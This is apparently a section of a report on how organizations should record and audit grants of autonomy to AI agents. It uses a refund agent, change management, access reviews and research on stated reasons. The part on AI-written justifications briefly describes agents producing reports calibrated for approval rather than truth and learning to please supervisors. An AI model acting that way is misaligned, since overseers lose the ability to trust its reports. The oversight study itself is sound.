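The record is honest, even about convenience being part of the reason. But it sets no limit on "small" and doesn't define "problems", so almost anything or nothing could count as one. "No issues" depends on a clerk who may not have been reading, and the manager approved their own request.

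A strong record might look like this, using the costs and test results from the earlier examples:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Refunds to the original card, under $200 per order, excluding gift cards |
| Old and new permission | Old: the clerk approves each refund. New: the agent pays without approval, up to $15,000 a day in total |
| Requester | Refunds manager |
| Approver | Head of payment risk |
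| Who benefits | The manager, whose budget pays for the clerk. The approver has no target for labor costs |
| Evidence and its date | By June 4, two people outside the refunds team had checked 1,000 proposals, drawn at random from April and May. They found 2 errors, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.63% on the error rate. In May, the clerk caught 6 of 20 seeded errors |
| Alternatives considered | Better screen for the clerk: even a perfect clerk would prevent only about $24 of losses a day, for $80 of labor. Fixed rule without an agent: it could decide only about half of these refunds |
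| Stated reason | The change saves 200 minutes of clerk time a day, worth $80. Wrong refunds should cost about $24 a day, and probably no more than $76 |
| Confidence | High for the current mix of refunds. Low on whether fraudsters will take advantage of the clerk's absence, which is why there is a daily cap |
| Reversal condition | Three errors in the 1,000 would have meant refusal. The clerk returns if a monthly check of 300 paid refunds finds three or more errors |
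| Expiry date | December 10, six months after the decision |
| Model and tool versions | Version numbers of the model, its instructions and the payment tool |

The threshold is three errors because a third error would have raised the upper limit to about 0.77%, above the break-even error rate of 0.67%. If the retailer set this threshold before anyone saw the results, the file should show that as well.

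A second reader can use the strong record to make predictions that the weak record doesn't support. If the checkers had found eight errors, the head of payment risk should have refused. The reader can even predict the effect of a change that the reversal condition doesn't mention. If the clerk's time were worth half as much, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.33%, so the same evidence would no longer have been enough.

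### Refusals and expansions found later

An organization should record refusals the same way it records approvals. If the file contains only approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the approver ever says no. A manager could also keep asking until someone agrees, and nobody would see the earlier refusals. A recorded refusal is useful to the manager too if it lists the evidence that would change the answer.

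ExxonMobil gave one of its own agents less autonomy than the agent's capability rating would have allowed, which is close to a partial refusal. The agent repairs gaps in a large data platform. Its supervisor component interprets a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes the work to specialized agents that locate the gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rated it at the fourth of five capability levels because it can plan and complete a multi-step task from a general goal. That rating would have allowed the fourth level of autonomy, at which people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps. The company keeps it at the third level, where a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions.

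Zheng and colleagues give reasons for both sides of that decision. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt downstream data, introduce errors that nobody notices or waste computing power. But people can check the agent's output against the true data and reverse its repairs, and each component takes only three or four steps. A later reviewer could conclude from this that better detection of corrupted data might justify more autonomy, since people can reverse a bad repair only if they notice it.

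The conditions for changing the level are less precise. The company might move between letting the agent only recommend repairs and letting it carry them out under supervision "as infrastructure matures and operational confidence grows". An auditor couldn't tell when that had happened. A testable condition might be that staff had deliberately broken 20 repair jobs and restored the data within an hour each time. Zheng and colleagues rule out the fourth level because the company isn't prepared to delegate that much on a platform its production depends on. That judgment is legitimate, but they give no reversal condition, so the team running the agent can't know what evidence would change it.

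Unrecorded expansions need a different kind of entry, because there was no decision to describe. Suppose a seeded check in May shows that the clerk has stopped reading. The retailer should record when and how it found out, when the lapse probably began, and what the agent did in the meantime. It should enter "none" under "stated reason". Someone then has to decide whether to accept the agent's greater autonomy, restore the review or restrict the agent. That decision should have a separate, dated record, because a backdated approval would hide that the agent had operated for weeks without one.

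Mistakes in the records should also be corrected without being erased. Lumbroso describes a public software project of his in which a draft recommended switching off an option by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off since 2022. The project withdrew the recommendation but kept the mistake on file, with a note that it was wrong. If the retailer finds that its 1,000 refunds weren't a random sample, it should add a correction and leave the original entry in place, so that an auditor can see what the approver believed at the time.

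### What current rules require

Official rules focus mostly on recording what an AI system does, and much less on recording why an organization gave it permission.

The European Union's AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties to high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires organizations that use these systems to monitor them, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

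These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the duties will start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

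A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even if it did, neither article would require the retailer to record why it let the agent issue refunds without a clerk's approval, or what evidence it had for that decision. The logs might show the day the change took effect, but a retailer that kept them for only the minimum six months would have deleted the relevant ones before an auditor arrived a year later. The closest either article comes to requiring a record of human judgment is for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results but don't have to include why anyone trusted the system.

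*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough even for the Act's purposes, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This is the paper's reading of the law, and regulators may disagree.

Singapore's guidance comes closer to requiring reasons. IMDA recommends keeping clear records of delegated authority and defining which events trigger a review when an agent changes. It also suggests that organizations can require a written justification before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. That justification covers a single action, such as one large payment, not a standing permission to make such payments. The framework, whose current version dates from May 2026, is voluntary. However, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*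 notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. ExxonMobil based its process for approving AI projects on it. Zheng and colleagues report that the process worked well for earlier kinds of AI but didn't define an agent or provide a structured way to decide how much autonomy to allow, so the company had to add both. An organization that wants a record of why it expanded an agent's permissions will probably have to write that requirement itself.

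### How much detail is worth the cost?

Writing a strong record for the refund agent might take two people two hours each. At $50 an hour, that is $200, which the labor savings would cover in two and a half days. Gathering the evidence would cost more. If each of the 1,000 checks takes three minutes, the checks would take 50 hours and cost $1,200 at the clerk's wage, which the savings would cover in 15 working days. Neither cost is a strong reason to skip the work when the permission may last for years.

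When a coding agent asks for permission dozens of times a day, filling in twelve fields each time would take longer than many of the tasks, and people would soon paste in the same answers. Lumbroso warns that any format becomes "a stamp with more boxes" if people fill it in and nobody checks it. He acknowledges that recording and checking both take work, though he hasn't measured how much. In his own software project, he asked for detail in proportion to the change.

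A case in IMDA suggests how to set the proportions. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security and permission changes.

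Dayos used the scores to decide how closely to supervise the agent, but severity and reversibility could also determine how much to write down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that work is safer to delegate when someone can easily check the result. However, an organization should not write less because review is impractical, since it has more need to explain why it granted a permission that is hard to supervise.

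| Kind of grant | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, easy to undo, small possible loss | A coding agent may edit files in a test project for one session | The software logs the user, permission, versions and expiry automatically. Nobody writes a reason |
| Standing permission with a limited loss | The refund agent may pay up to $20 per order, with a daily cap | The same log, plus a sentence each on the reason, evidence, labor saved and reversal condition |
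| Large or irreversible possible loss, or little chance to check | An agent may delete customer records or change access rights | All twelve fields, an approver who doesn't benefit, and a second reader who tests the record |

The retailer's request for refunds up to $200 falls between the second and third rows. A full record makes sense because the permission covers 200 payments a day and the retailer may not get the money back.

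People could avoid the heavier requirements by splitting one large request into several small ones. Raising the ceiling from $20 to $50, then $100, then $200 might never look like a major change. The amount of detail recorded should depend on everything the agent will be able to do after the change, not on the size of the latest step.

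## Can the stated reasons be believed?

In the strong record for the refund agent, the stated reason is 200 minutes of clerk time saved each day, and the evidence is 1,000 checked refunds. An auditor can confirm both figures and still not know whether either one influenced the decision. The manager may have made the decision because they were tired of the clerk's complaints, then looked for figures afterwards. They may be hiding this, or may sincerely believe that the test results led to the decision.

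### Do people know why they decided?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgments. When asked for a reason, they name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when it happens to be the real one.

In one study, 52 passersby compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent, for which the expected answer was Tide. On average, the related word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students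 mostly gave other reasons for their answers, such as Tide being the best-known brand.

People also blamed things that had made no difference. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall rated the film no lower than other students did, but 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that skeptics have misread the stocking study by confusing the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper could be aware of how they compared the stockings without knowing why the comparison favored the right-hand pair. That would only partly reassure an auditor, because weariness with approvals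 could be the kind of cause that a manager overlooks.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and some of them cited features that only the rejected face had.

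Many of those people may have noticed and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer, and each person encountered eight swaps. They reported 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later revealed the trick, people correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise. Of the ten people who never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had just given reasons for the picture in front of them.

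When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces and 23 new people, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not pointed out at the time. They also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had pointed out, so poor memory probably explains part of the difference.

These results make people look more self-aware, but they don't make written reasons more trustworthy. Some participants knowingly justified a choice they hadn't made because someone had asked them to. An organization that requires a reason for every autonomy grant makes the same request, and an approver who barely thought about the grant may well respond the same way.

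*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can report their reasons. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two movies, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or nearby traffic. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. Decision scientists had expected only 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy described the weights less accurately than the person did. Participants were worse at describing their overall method, such as whether they had relied on a single attribute. Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with 17% expected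 by chance.

Morris and colleagues told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the participants had nothing to gain from a flattering answer. A manager lacks both advantages. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that self-reports are most likely to fail when little supported the decision in the first place, because people then confidently invent explanations. An approver who compared an error rate with a limit can probably report having done so, but one who signed after a glance is more likely to make up a plausible reason. The retailer should therefore tell approvers, before they look at the evidence, that they will have to say what mattered most.

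### What people write when software asks for a reason

Hospitals have years of experience with requiring people to give reasons. Their prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions, and doctors who override a warning often have to give a reason.

Stated reasons can explain almost nothing. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overridden medication-related alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override", which only restates what happened, for another 43.4%. So about 81% of the entries explained nothing. Doctors typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of that text was nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

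But when two clinical pharmacists examined 307 of these overrides, they judged 79.5% appropriate. One kind of warning accounted for about 80% of all warnings, but the sample contained similar numbers of most kinds, so the share for all 4.2 million could be quite different. Still, an empty reason was poor evidence of a bad decision. The doctors were receiving far more warnings than they needed, and many probably had a good reason they didn't bother to enter.

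A specific reason can be misleading too. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings in American primary care. The most common reason given was "will monitor as recommended". Reviewers considered 121 of the overrides with this reason medically appropriate, but the medical records showed that prescribers had done the monitoring in only 35.5% of them. Of 35 prescribers who had said they would adjust the dose, 60% did so. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, so others may have followed through more often. In another 80 cases, prescribers chose "other" and typed nothing, but reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them.

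The reasons are also supposed to help the next person who handles the decision. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (2007) examined whether pharmacists at six medical centers for American veterans could use prescribers' reasons to check prescriptions. According to a summary, *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, prescribers gave no reason for 53% of the most serious warnings. Only 43% of the reasons given helped pharmacists judge the risk, and some of the typed ones were sarcastic.

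Australia's national health record system lets a clinic or pharmacy override a patient's privacy settings in an emergency. For *Handling of personal information* (2024), the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used this override in 2022, according to the system's logs. Of the 222 that answered the question, 65% said they hadn't used it. Only 5% of respondents gave no legally valid reason for using emergency access, but 31% said the question didn't apply to them, and the others described their reasons in general rather than explaining particular entries in the log. Only 28% said they made a record each time. If an auditor asks a manager in a year's time why the retailer switched on auto-approve, the answer could be just as respectable and uninformative.

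Police forces have had related problems with the reasons officers record for stopping or searching people. In 2013, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that 27% of the 8,783 stop-and-search records it examined did not contain sufficient grounds for a lawful search. In New York, a federal court found in Floyd v. City of New York (2013) that officers named no specific suspected crime in 1% of street stops in 2004 and 36% in 2009. The recorded reasons became less specific over a period when the number of stops rose sharply.

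These figures don't measure lying. A doctor who promised to monitor a patient may have meant it and forgotten, and an officer with good grounds may have described them badly. The figures do show that an organization can collect a reason for every decision and still learn very little about the decisions.

### What makes a reason more informative

One improvement is to offer a better list of reasons. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) cites earlier research in which tailoring the list raised the rate of appropriate answers by about 12%. It also examines "inaccurate warning," a reason that prescribers in intensive care chose for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined the 93 that involved serious kinds of warning and judged 66% of those overrides appropriate. The figure was 83% for allergy warnings, often because the patient had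 already taken the drug safely. It was zero out of 15 for drug interactions, because the warnings were accurate and the prescribers had dismissed them anyway. The stated reason was therefore useful evidence about allergy warnings but misleading about drug interactions, and the hospital could learn this only by checking a sample.

The retailer could replace a vague option such as "business need" with "saves clerk time", "test results met the limit" and "customers were waiting too long", and let the manager choose more than one. "Saves clerk time" has to be an acceptable answer, because managers will learn to choose something else if the retailer treats convenience as embarrassing. The retailer should also check whether managers do what they promise. If a manager writes "we will check 300 paid refunds a month", an auditor can test that claim, as Slight and colleagues did with the prescribers.

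The reasons people give can also depend on who they expect to read them. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, covers experiments in which people had to justify their judgments to someone else. People thought most self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and had a legitimate reason to ask. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to move toward that view, and those who learned about the audience only after committing themselves tended to defend what they had already decided.

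With many approval forms, the manager decides before filling in the form and knows that the company wants to use more agents. The retailer could address both problems by telling the head of payment risk in advance that a randomly chosen reviewer from another department will ask about the decision. The reviewer shouldn't reveal a preference for or against agents.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish between holding people accountable for how they decide and for how things turn out. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, students invested in one of two beers, learned that it had sold badly, and then divided more money between the two. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided put less into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the results. People judged on results may feel they have to prove their first choice right.

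Judging autonomy grants by results alone would also reward luck. An agent approved without evidence may run for a year without a serious error, while a carefully tested one may face a new kind of fraud in its first week. But people can satisfy a process review by filling in every field, so the retailer shouldn't ignore results either. It can use them to check the forecasts in the record. If losses run at $150 a day, about twice the highest figure in the strong record, someone should find out whether the forecast was careless or the refunds have changed, before blaming anyone.

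### How courts test an official reason

American courts often judge whether a government agency's stated reason for a decision is good enough, and occasionally whether it is the real one. Two Supreme Court cases are useful models for an auditor.

SEC v. Chenery (1943) concerned the Securities and Exchange Commission's refusal to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. The agency based its order on principles it took from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court held that those decisions didn't support the order, and declined to uphold it on grounds the agency hadn't relied on, because a court must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The agency reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own expertise, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. An agency may therefore replace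 a bad reason with a better one, but it has to make a new decision and take responsibility for it.

Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) concerned a stated reason that was acceptable in itself. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had tried to get other officials to request it before he approached the attorney general. After making the request, the Justice Department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of meeting its need for data.

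The Court concluded that the voting-rights explanation was contrived and sent the decision back to the agency, even though it found that the evidence could have supported adding the question. In the terms used for the refund agent, this was close to a sound grant for a poor reason, and the Court still wouldn't accept it without an honest explanation. But the Court also said that officials may start with a policy in mind and look for support for it, and that an unstated additional motive doesn't by itself invalidate a decision. Likewise, a manager who wanted auto-approve from the start has done nothing wrong, as long as the stated reason was also a real one.

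An organization could borrow several of the courts' tests:

| What the courts considered | What an auditor could ask at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Reasons given at the time | Does the June record support the grant without explanations that people added later? |
| Order of events | Had the manager already promised the clerk's hours to another team when the tests began? |
| Origin of the request | Did the fraud team ask for the change, or did the manager ask the fraud team to ask? |
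| Response to alternatives | If the reason was saved labor, did the manager seriously consider a fixed rule that might save as much? |

The last question is especially useful because the auditor doesn't have to guess what anyone is thinking. A manager who really wants to save labor should be interested in another way to save it. The manager may have a good reason to reject the alternative, but one who won't discuss it probably has some other goal.

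Other parts of the legal model transfer less well. Courts usually avoid investigating what officials were thinking unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. A company can search its own staff's messages more freely, but if it did so after every grant, people would stop putting their real reasons in writing. It makes more sense to search only when a grant is high-stakes and the dates or documents already contradict the stated reason. A company can also ask for a new decision, with a new date, whenever the recorded reason doesn't hold up, without having to prove pretext.

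### When an AI writes the justification

A detailed justification used to be a modest sign that its writer had thought about the decision, because writing it took time and some knowledge of the case. A manager can now ask an AI model to fill in all twelve fields of a permission-change record in less than a minute. The result may be clearer than what the manager would have written, but its length and polish no longer indicate that anyone considered the evidence.

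Lumbroso describes the danger as "explanation-shaped output calibrated for approval rather than truth". He gives the example of a coding agent that reports resolving a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The reader can't tell from the report alone whether it is an honest account or a way to avoid further questions. The reader would also need to see the changed code and a reason that can be checked, for example that the older version still referred to something the developers had removed.

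Lumbroso cites two studies of how readers respond to such explanations. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. They also found that people relied on the answers more selectively when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. For the retailer, then, a link to the 1,000 checked refunds is more useful than another paragraph about how carefully people checked them.

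The problem is worse if the agent drafts the request for its own autonomy. Lumbroso shares Mitchell and colleagues' concern that approvals can teach an agent to please its supervisor. If the retailer used past approvals to improve the drafts, the requests could become more persuasive without the refunds becoming more accurate. Requiring a reversal condition doesn't prevent this, since a model can invent one, but reviewers can at least test the condition, and an invented one may fail.

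The retailer should keep the manager's prompt with the record so that an auditor can see how the manager used the model. A manager who typed "Write a justification for auto-approve" had already reached the conclusion, whereas "Do these results support auto-approve?" can be answered with a no. As in Lumbroso's test, the auditor could also rerun the prompt with one fact changed, such as an error count high enough that auto-approve should be refused. If the model still produces a confident argument for approval, the original draft was no evidence that the results supported the grant. The manager may have judged the results carefully anyway, so the auditor should ask the manager to explain the decision without the draft.

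Banning AI drafts would be hard to enforce and would give up some benefits. A model could detect that a test took place after the decision, that a link is broken, or that a manager has used the same paragraph in six requests. Lumbroso's convention requires every report of completed work to list what the writer did not verify. A model can draft that list too, but each item still gives the approver something specific to ask about.

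### What an insincere log can still establish

An auditor can check much of what a manager gives as a reason, even if the reason is false. If the manager claims that auto-approve will save 200 minutes a day, the auditor can look at the clerk's hours three months later. If the hours haven't fallen, either the forecast was wrong or the manager had some other purpose, and in both cases the retailer has a reason to reconsider the grant.

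The log also records the explanation at the time of the decision, so a manager who cited labor savings in June can't credibly tell an auditor a year later that the point was to shorten customers' waits. It also shows what people knew. The strong record includes the clerk's score of 6 out of 20, so the head of payment risk can't claim to have believed that the clerk was catching most errors. Finally, the log lets the retailer hold people to their own standards. If the head of payment risk refused another team's agent because its error rate might be as high as 0.8%, approving a similar action at 1% needs an explanation. One such pair of decisions proves little, since the costs may differ, but an auditor with many grants can look for a pattern.

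Even a reason nobody believes is evidence of what its writer thought the organization would accept. Suppose every request for more autonomy in a given year cites test results and none mentions saving time, while the company cuts its reviewing staff by half. The auditor may not be able to tell which requests were insincere, but could reasonably conclude that people don't feel free to give convenience as a reason, and that the company is making these decisions without openly comparing the labor saved with the risk.

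## What has worked in IT change control and access reviews?

Companies decided which actions needed a person's approval long before they had AI agents. IT departments approve changes to the systems they run, and managers periodically confirm who may use those systems. In both cases people often approve nearly everything, as the refund clerk did, and researchers and regulators have measured some of the results.

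### How change management works

Change management is how an organization decides whether and how to alter a running computer system, for example by installing a new version of its payment software. Much of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services. ITU Online's *Change Management ITIL*, a training guide, describes the usual sequence. The requester records what will change and why. Someone then assesses the risk, including which customers and other systems a failure would affect, and a person with authority over the system approves or refuses the change. The team makes the change with a plan for undoing it, commonly testing it first and reviewing the result afterwards.

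The refunds manager's request fits the same sequence:

| Step | New version of the payment software | Auto-approve for refunds under $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An engineer asks to install it | The manager asks to drop the clerk's approval |
| Impact assessment | Which other systems would fail with it? | How many wrong refunds could go out, and at what cost? |
| Approval | Owner of the payment system | Head of payment risk |
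| Test | Engineers run it on a copy of the system | The agent works through past cases with known answers |
| Rollback plan | Reinstall the old version | Bring back the clerk's approval |
| Review afterwards | Did it cause an outage? | Do checks of paid refunds match the forecast? |

The match is weakest at rollback, because restoring the old setting won't recover money the agent has already paid out.

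According to the official guidance quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, change enablement is meant to maximize the number of successful changes by assessing risks properly. Wanting to get more done is therefore a respectable motive in this field, and people can state it openly.

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls for US federal systems, requires several of these steps. Organizations that follow it must analyze the likely effects of a change before making it. For systems where a failure could do serious harm, they must also review and test proposed changes, document their decisions, and check, at intervals they choose, whether users still need their privileges. The catalog itself isn't evidence that these requirements work.

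### How a change earns pre-approval

ITIL sorts changes into three kinds, which Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a guide from a university IT department, describes roughly as follows:

- **Normal changes** need an assessment in proportion to their risk, then a decision by someone with the authority to make it. For high-impact changes, that person may consult a change advisory board, a group that meets to consider proposals.
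- **Emergency changes** have to happen as soon as possible, for example to end a major outage.
- **Standard changes** are routine, low-risk and documented. The organization approves the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it without a new assessment.

Standard changes are the closest existing counterpart to auto-approve. The retailer would assess the new setting once, as a normal change. Each refund the agent then paid would resemble a standard change.

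Metro State's *Change Management* requires a standard change to have a defined trigger and tasks that are well known, documented and proven. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the documentation for a change-management product, adds that staff should make the change frequently and that it should have "a proven history of success". Neither sets a minimum number of successes. By the formula for clean records, a change that has succeeded five times in a row could still have a failure rate of 45%, though many people would accept that record.

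An IT department can often manage with so few because it also understands the procedure. A script that restarts a server follows the same steps every time, so an engineer can read it and predict most of what it will do. The refund agent makes a new decision for every customer. Pre-approving its refunds would mean approving a decision-maker instead of a procedure, so the retailer would have to rely much more on counting errors. The vendor can also replace the model, which would be like rewriting the script while keeping its old approval.

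There is less guidance on how a change loses pre-approval. vsdevknowledge's *Change Management*, a set of exam notes, covers it in a single sentence, stating that a standard change may become a normal one if it becomes riskier. This depends on someone noticing the risk. The software company Atlassian instead argues that an organization should be able to pre-approve a higher share of changes as it learns from past incidents. Atlassian sells change-management software, and the same incident records could equally show that the organization should pre-approve fewer changes.

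### Does formal approval make changes safer?

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research program that surveys people who build and run software. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of research and data from over 31,000 professionals. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarizes the report's finding that approval by an advisory board or senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance. The researchers found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

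*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by members of the same group, was harsher about external approval. As quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, it reported that teams with external approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, with no difference in the share of changes that failed. The book called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to a summary in Study Notes' *Management Practices for Software*, teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better, and requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

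DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. The 2019 data supported this, according to a passage from the report quoted by Redgate, a database software company. The explanation is slightly at odds with the finding that approval was unrelated to failure rates, unless approval also prevents some failures.

A survey can't easily exclude that possibility. DORA acknowledges that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If troubled organizations add them, and the approvals then prevent some failures, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation. Teams without an approval process may also run simpler systems. Respondents also estimate their own results. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), they gave the approximate percentage of changes that degrade service and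 need fixing, and about 83% put it above 4%. The surveys give good reason to suspect that external approval slows teams down, but weaker evidence that it prevents no failures.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analyzed over a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019 and found that 98.4% caused no incident, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that at some firms the board had not rejected any. Major changes were still twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

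The FCA suggested that these boards may do more to keep changes from colliding, as flight control does for planes, than to check their quality. But a 90% approval rate is as ambiguous as the clerk's 300 approvals. Teams may prepare more carefully because they expect questions from the board. Major changes are also more complex, so they might have failed even more often without the board's review. To find out, someone would have to compare changes of similar difficulty that did and didn't go before a board.

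DORA's findings don't give a manager much reason to drop the clerk. The clerk handles refunds all day and sees each proposal, so the job is closer to peer review, which DORA recommends together with automated tests. The findings are a better argument against sending every small autonomy grant to a distant committee. DORA also warns that when every change must go through the same process, people can't give enough attention to the risky ones.

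AI has raised the number of changes these processes must handle. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI improved throughput that year but often reduced stability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak controls, since more changes cause more problems when teams lack strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. The survey is again correlational, and 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, so it mostly covers people working with AI assistance rather than agents acting alone.

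In a more recent case, InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the increase in code changes by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. This is close to what DORA would advise. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers absorbed the extra work instead.

### Emergency changes

An emergency process lets people act before the usual assessment is complete, so they may be tempted to use it to avoid the assessment. Suppose a holiday sale triples the refund queue, and the manager declares an emergency and switches on auto-approve that afternoon. The emergency may be real, but if the setting is still on in February, the retailer has made a permanent grant of autonomy without assessing it.

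The FCA found that emergency changes were less likely to fail, although according to the vsdevknowledge notes they have a high failure rate. The FCA wasn't sure why, but suggested that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident was already open. If an incident was already open, further trouble might not have been logged as a new one. Teams could also lower the failure rate for emergency changes by labeling easy, routine changes as emergencies to skip the queue.

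An auditor can't tell from the failure rate alone which explanation is right, but can look at individual changes. A genuine emergency should have an incident that began before the change, and a team that declares emergencies mainly in the week before a deadline should have to explain why. DORA recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies, which would remove much of the temptation to declare false ones.

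### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no one person controls a process from beginning to end. In change management, someone other than the author must approve the change. DORA recommends meeting this requirement through peer review, with the comments and approvals kept in the software where the team works, so a company doesn't need an approval board for it.

At the retailer, the refunds manager could request auto-approve, the head of payment risk could decide whether to allow it, and an engineer could change the setting. The agent should not be able to change the setting, and the retailer has to enforce this through the permissions of the agent's account because the outage at Amazon Web Services showed that a written rule isn't enough.

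Having a second agent approve the first agent's work may separate their duties only formally. If both run on the same model, they may misread a return policy in the same way. Two people can fail similarly if they share a target for labor costs.

The case for separation of duties rests mostly on logic and long practice. Someone acting alone faces no check, and a second person helps only if they are willing and able to refuse. DORA's results on peer review measure how well teams deliver software, not how much fraud or error the second person prevents.

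### How access reviews become mass approval

Employees collect permissions as they change roles and join projects, and rarely ask to have any removed. In an access review, managers or system owners go through a list of who has access to what and decide whether each person should keep it. Laws and industry rules require many organizations to do this regularly.

For *To authorize or not authorize*, Jaferian and colleagues (2014) interviewed people about access reviews. The difficulties included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of the reviews, human error and exceptional cases. To decide well, a reviewer needs to know the employee's job, what the permission does and how the employee got it. A department head looking at several hundred cryptic permission names may know none of this. Removing access that someone needs will quickly bring a complaint, while leaving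 unnecessary access in place usually has no visible effect.

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, cite a case study of a real review in which people revoked only 1.2% of the permissions. They also asked ten specialists what share of permissions is excessive in mid-sized and large organizations, and the average answer was 22.8%. If that were true of the company in the case study, its reviewers would have caught about one excessive permission in 19. But the specialists were estimating for organizations in general, and this company may have had few excessive permissions to revoke. A low revocation rate, like a low correction rate, can mean either that reviewers missed problems or that there were few to find.

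One specialist described requiring reviewers to add a note to each permission. A reviewer typed question marks into every box.

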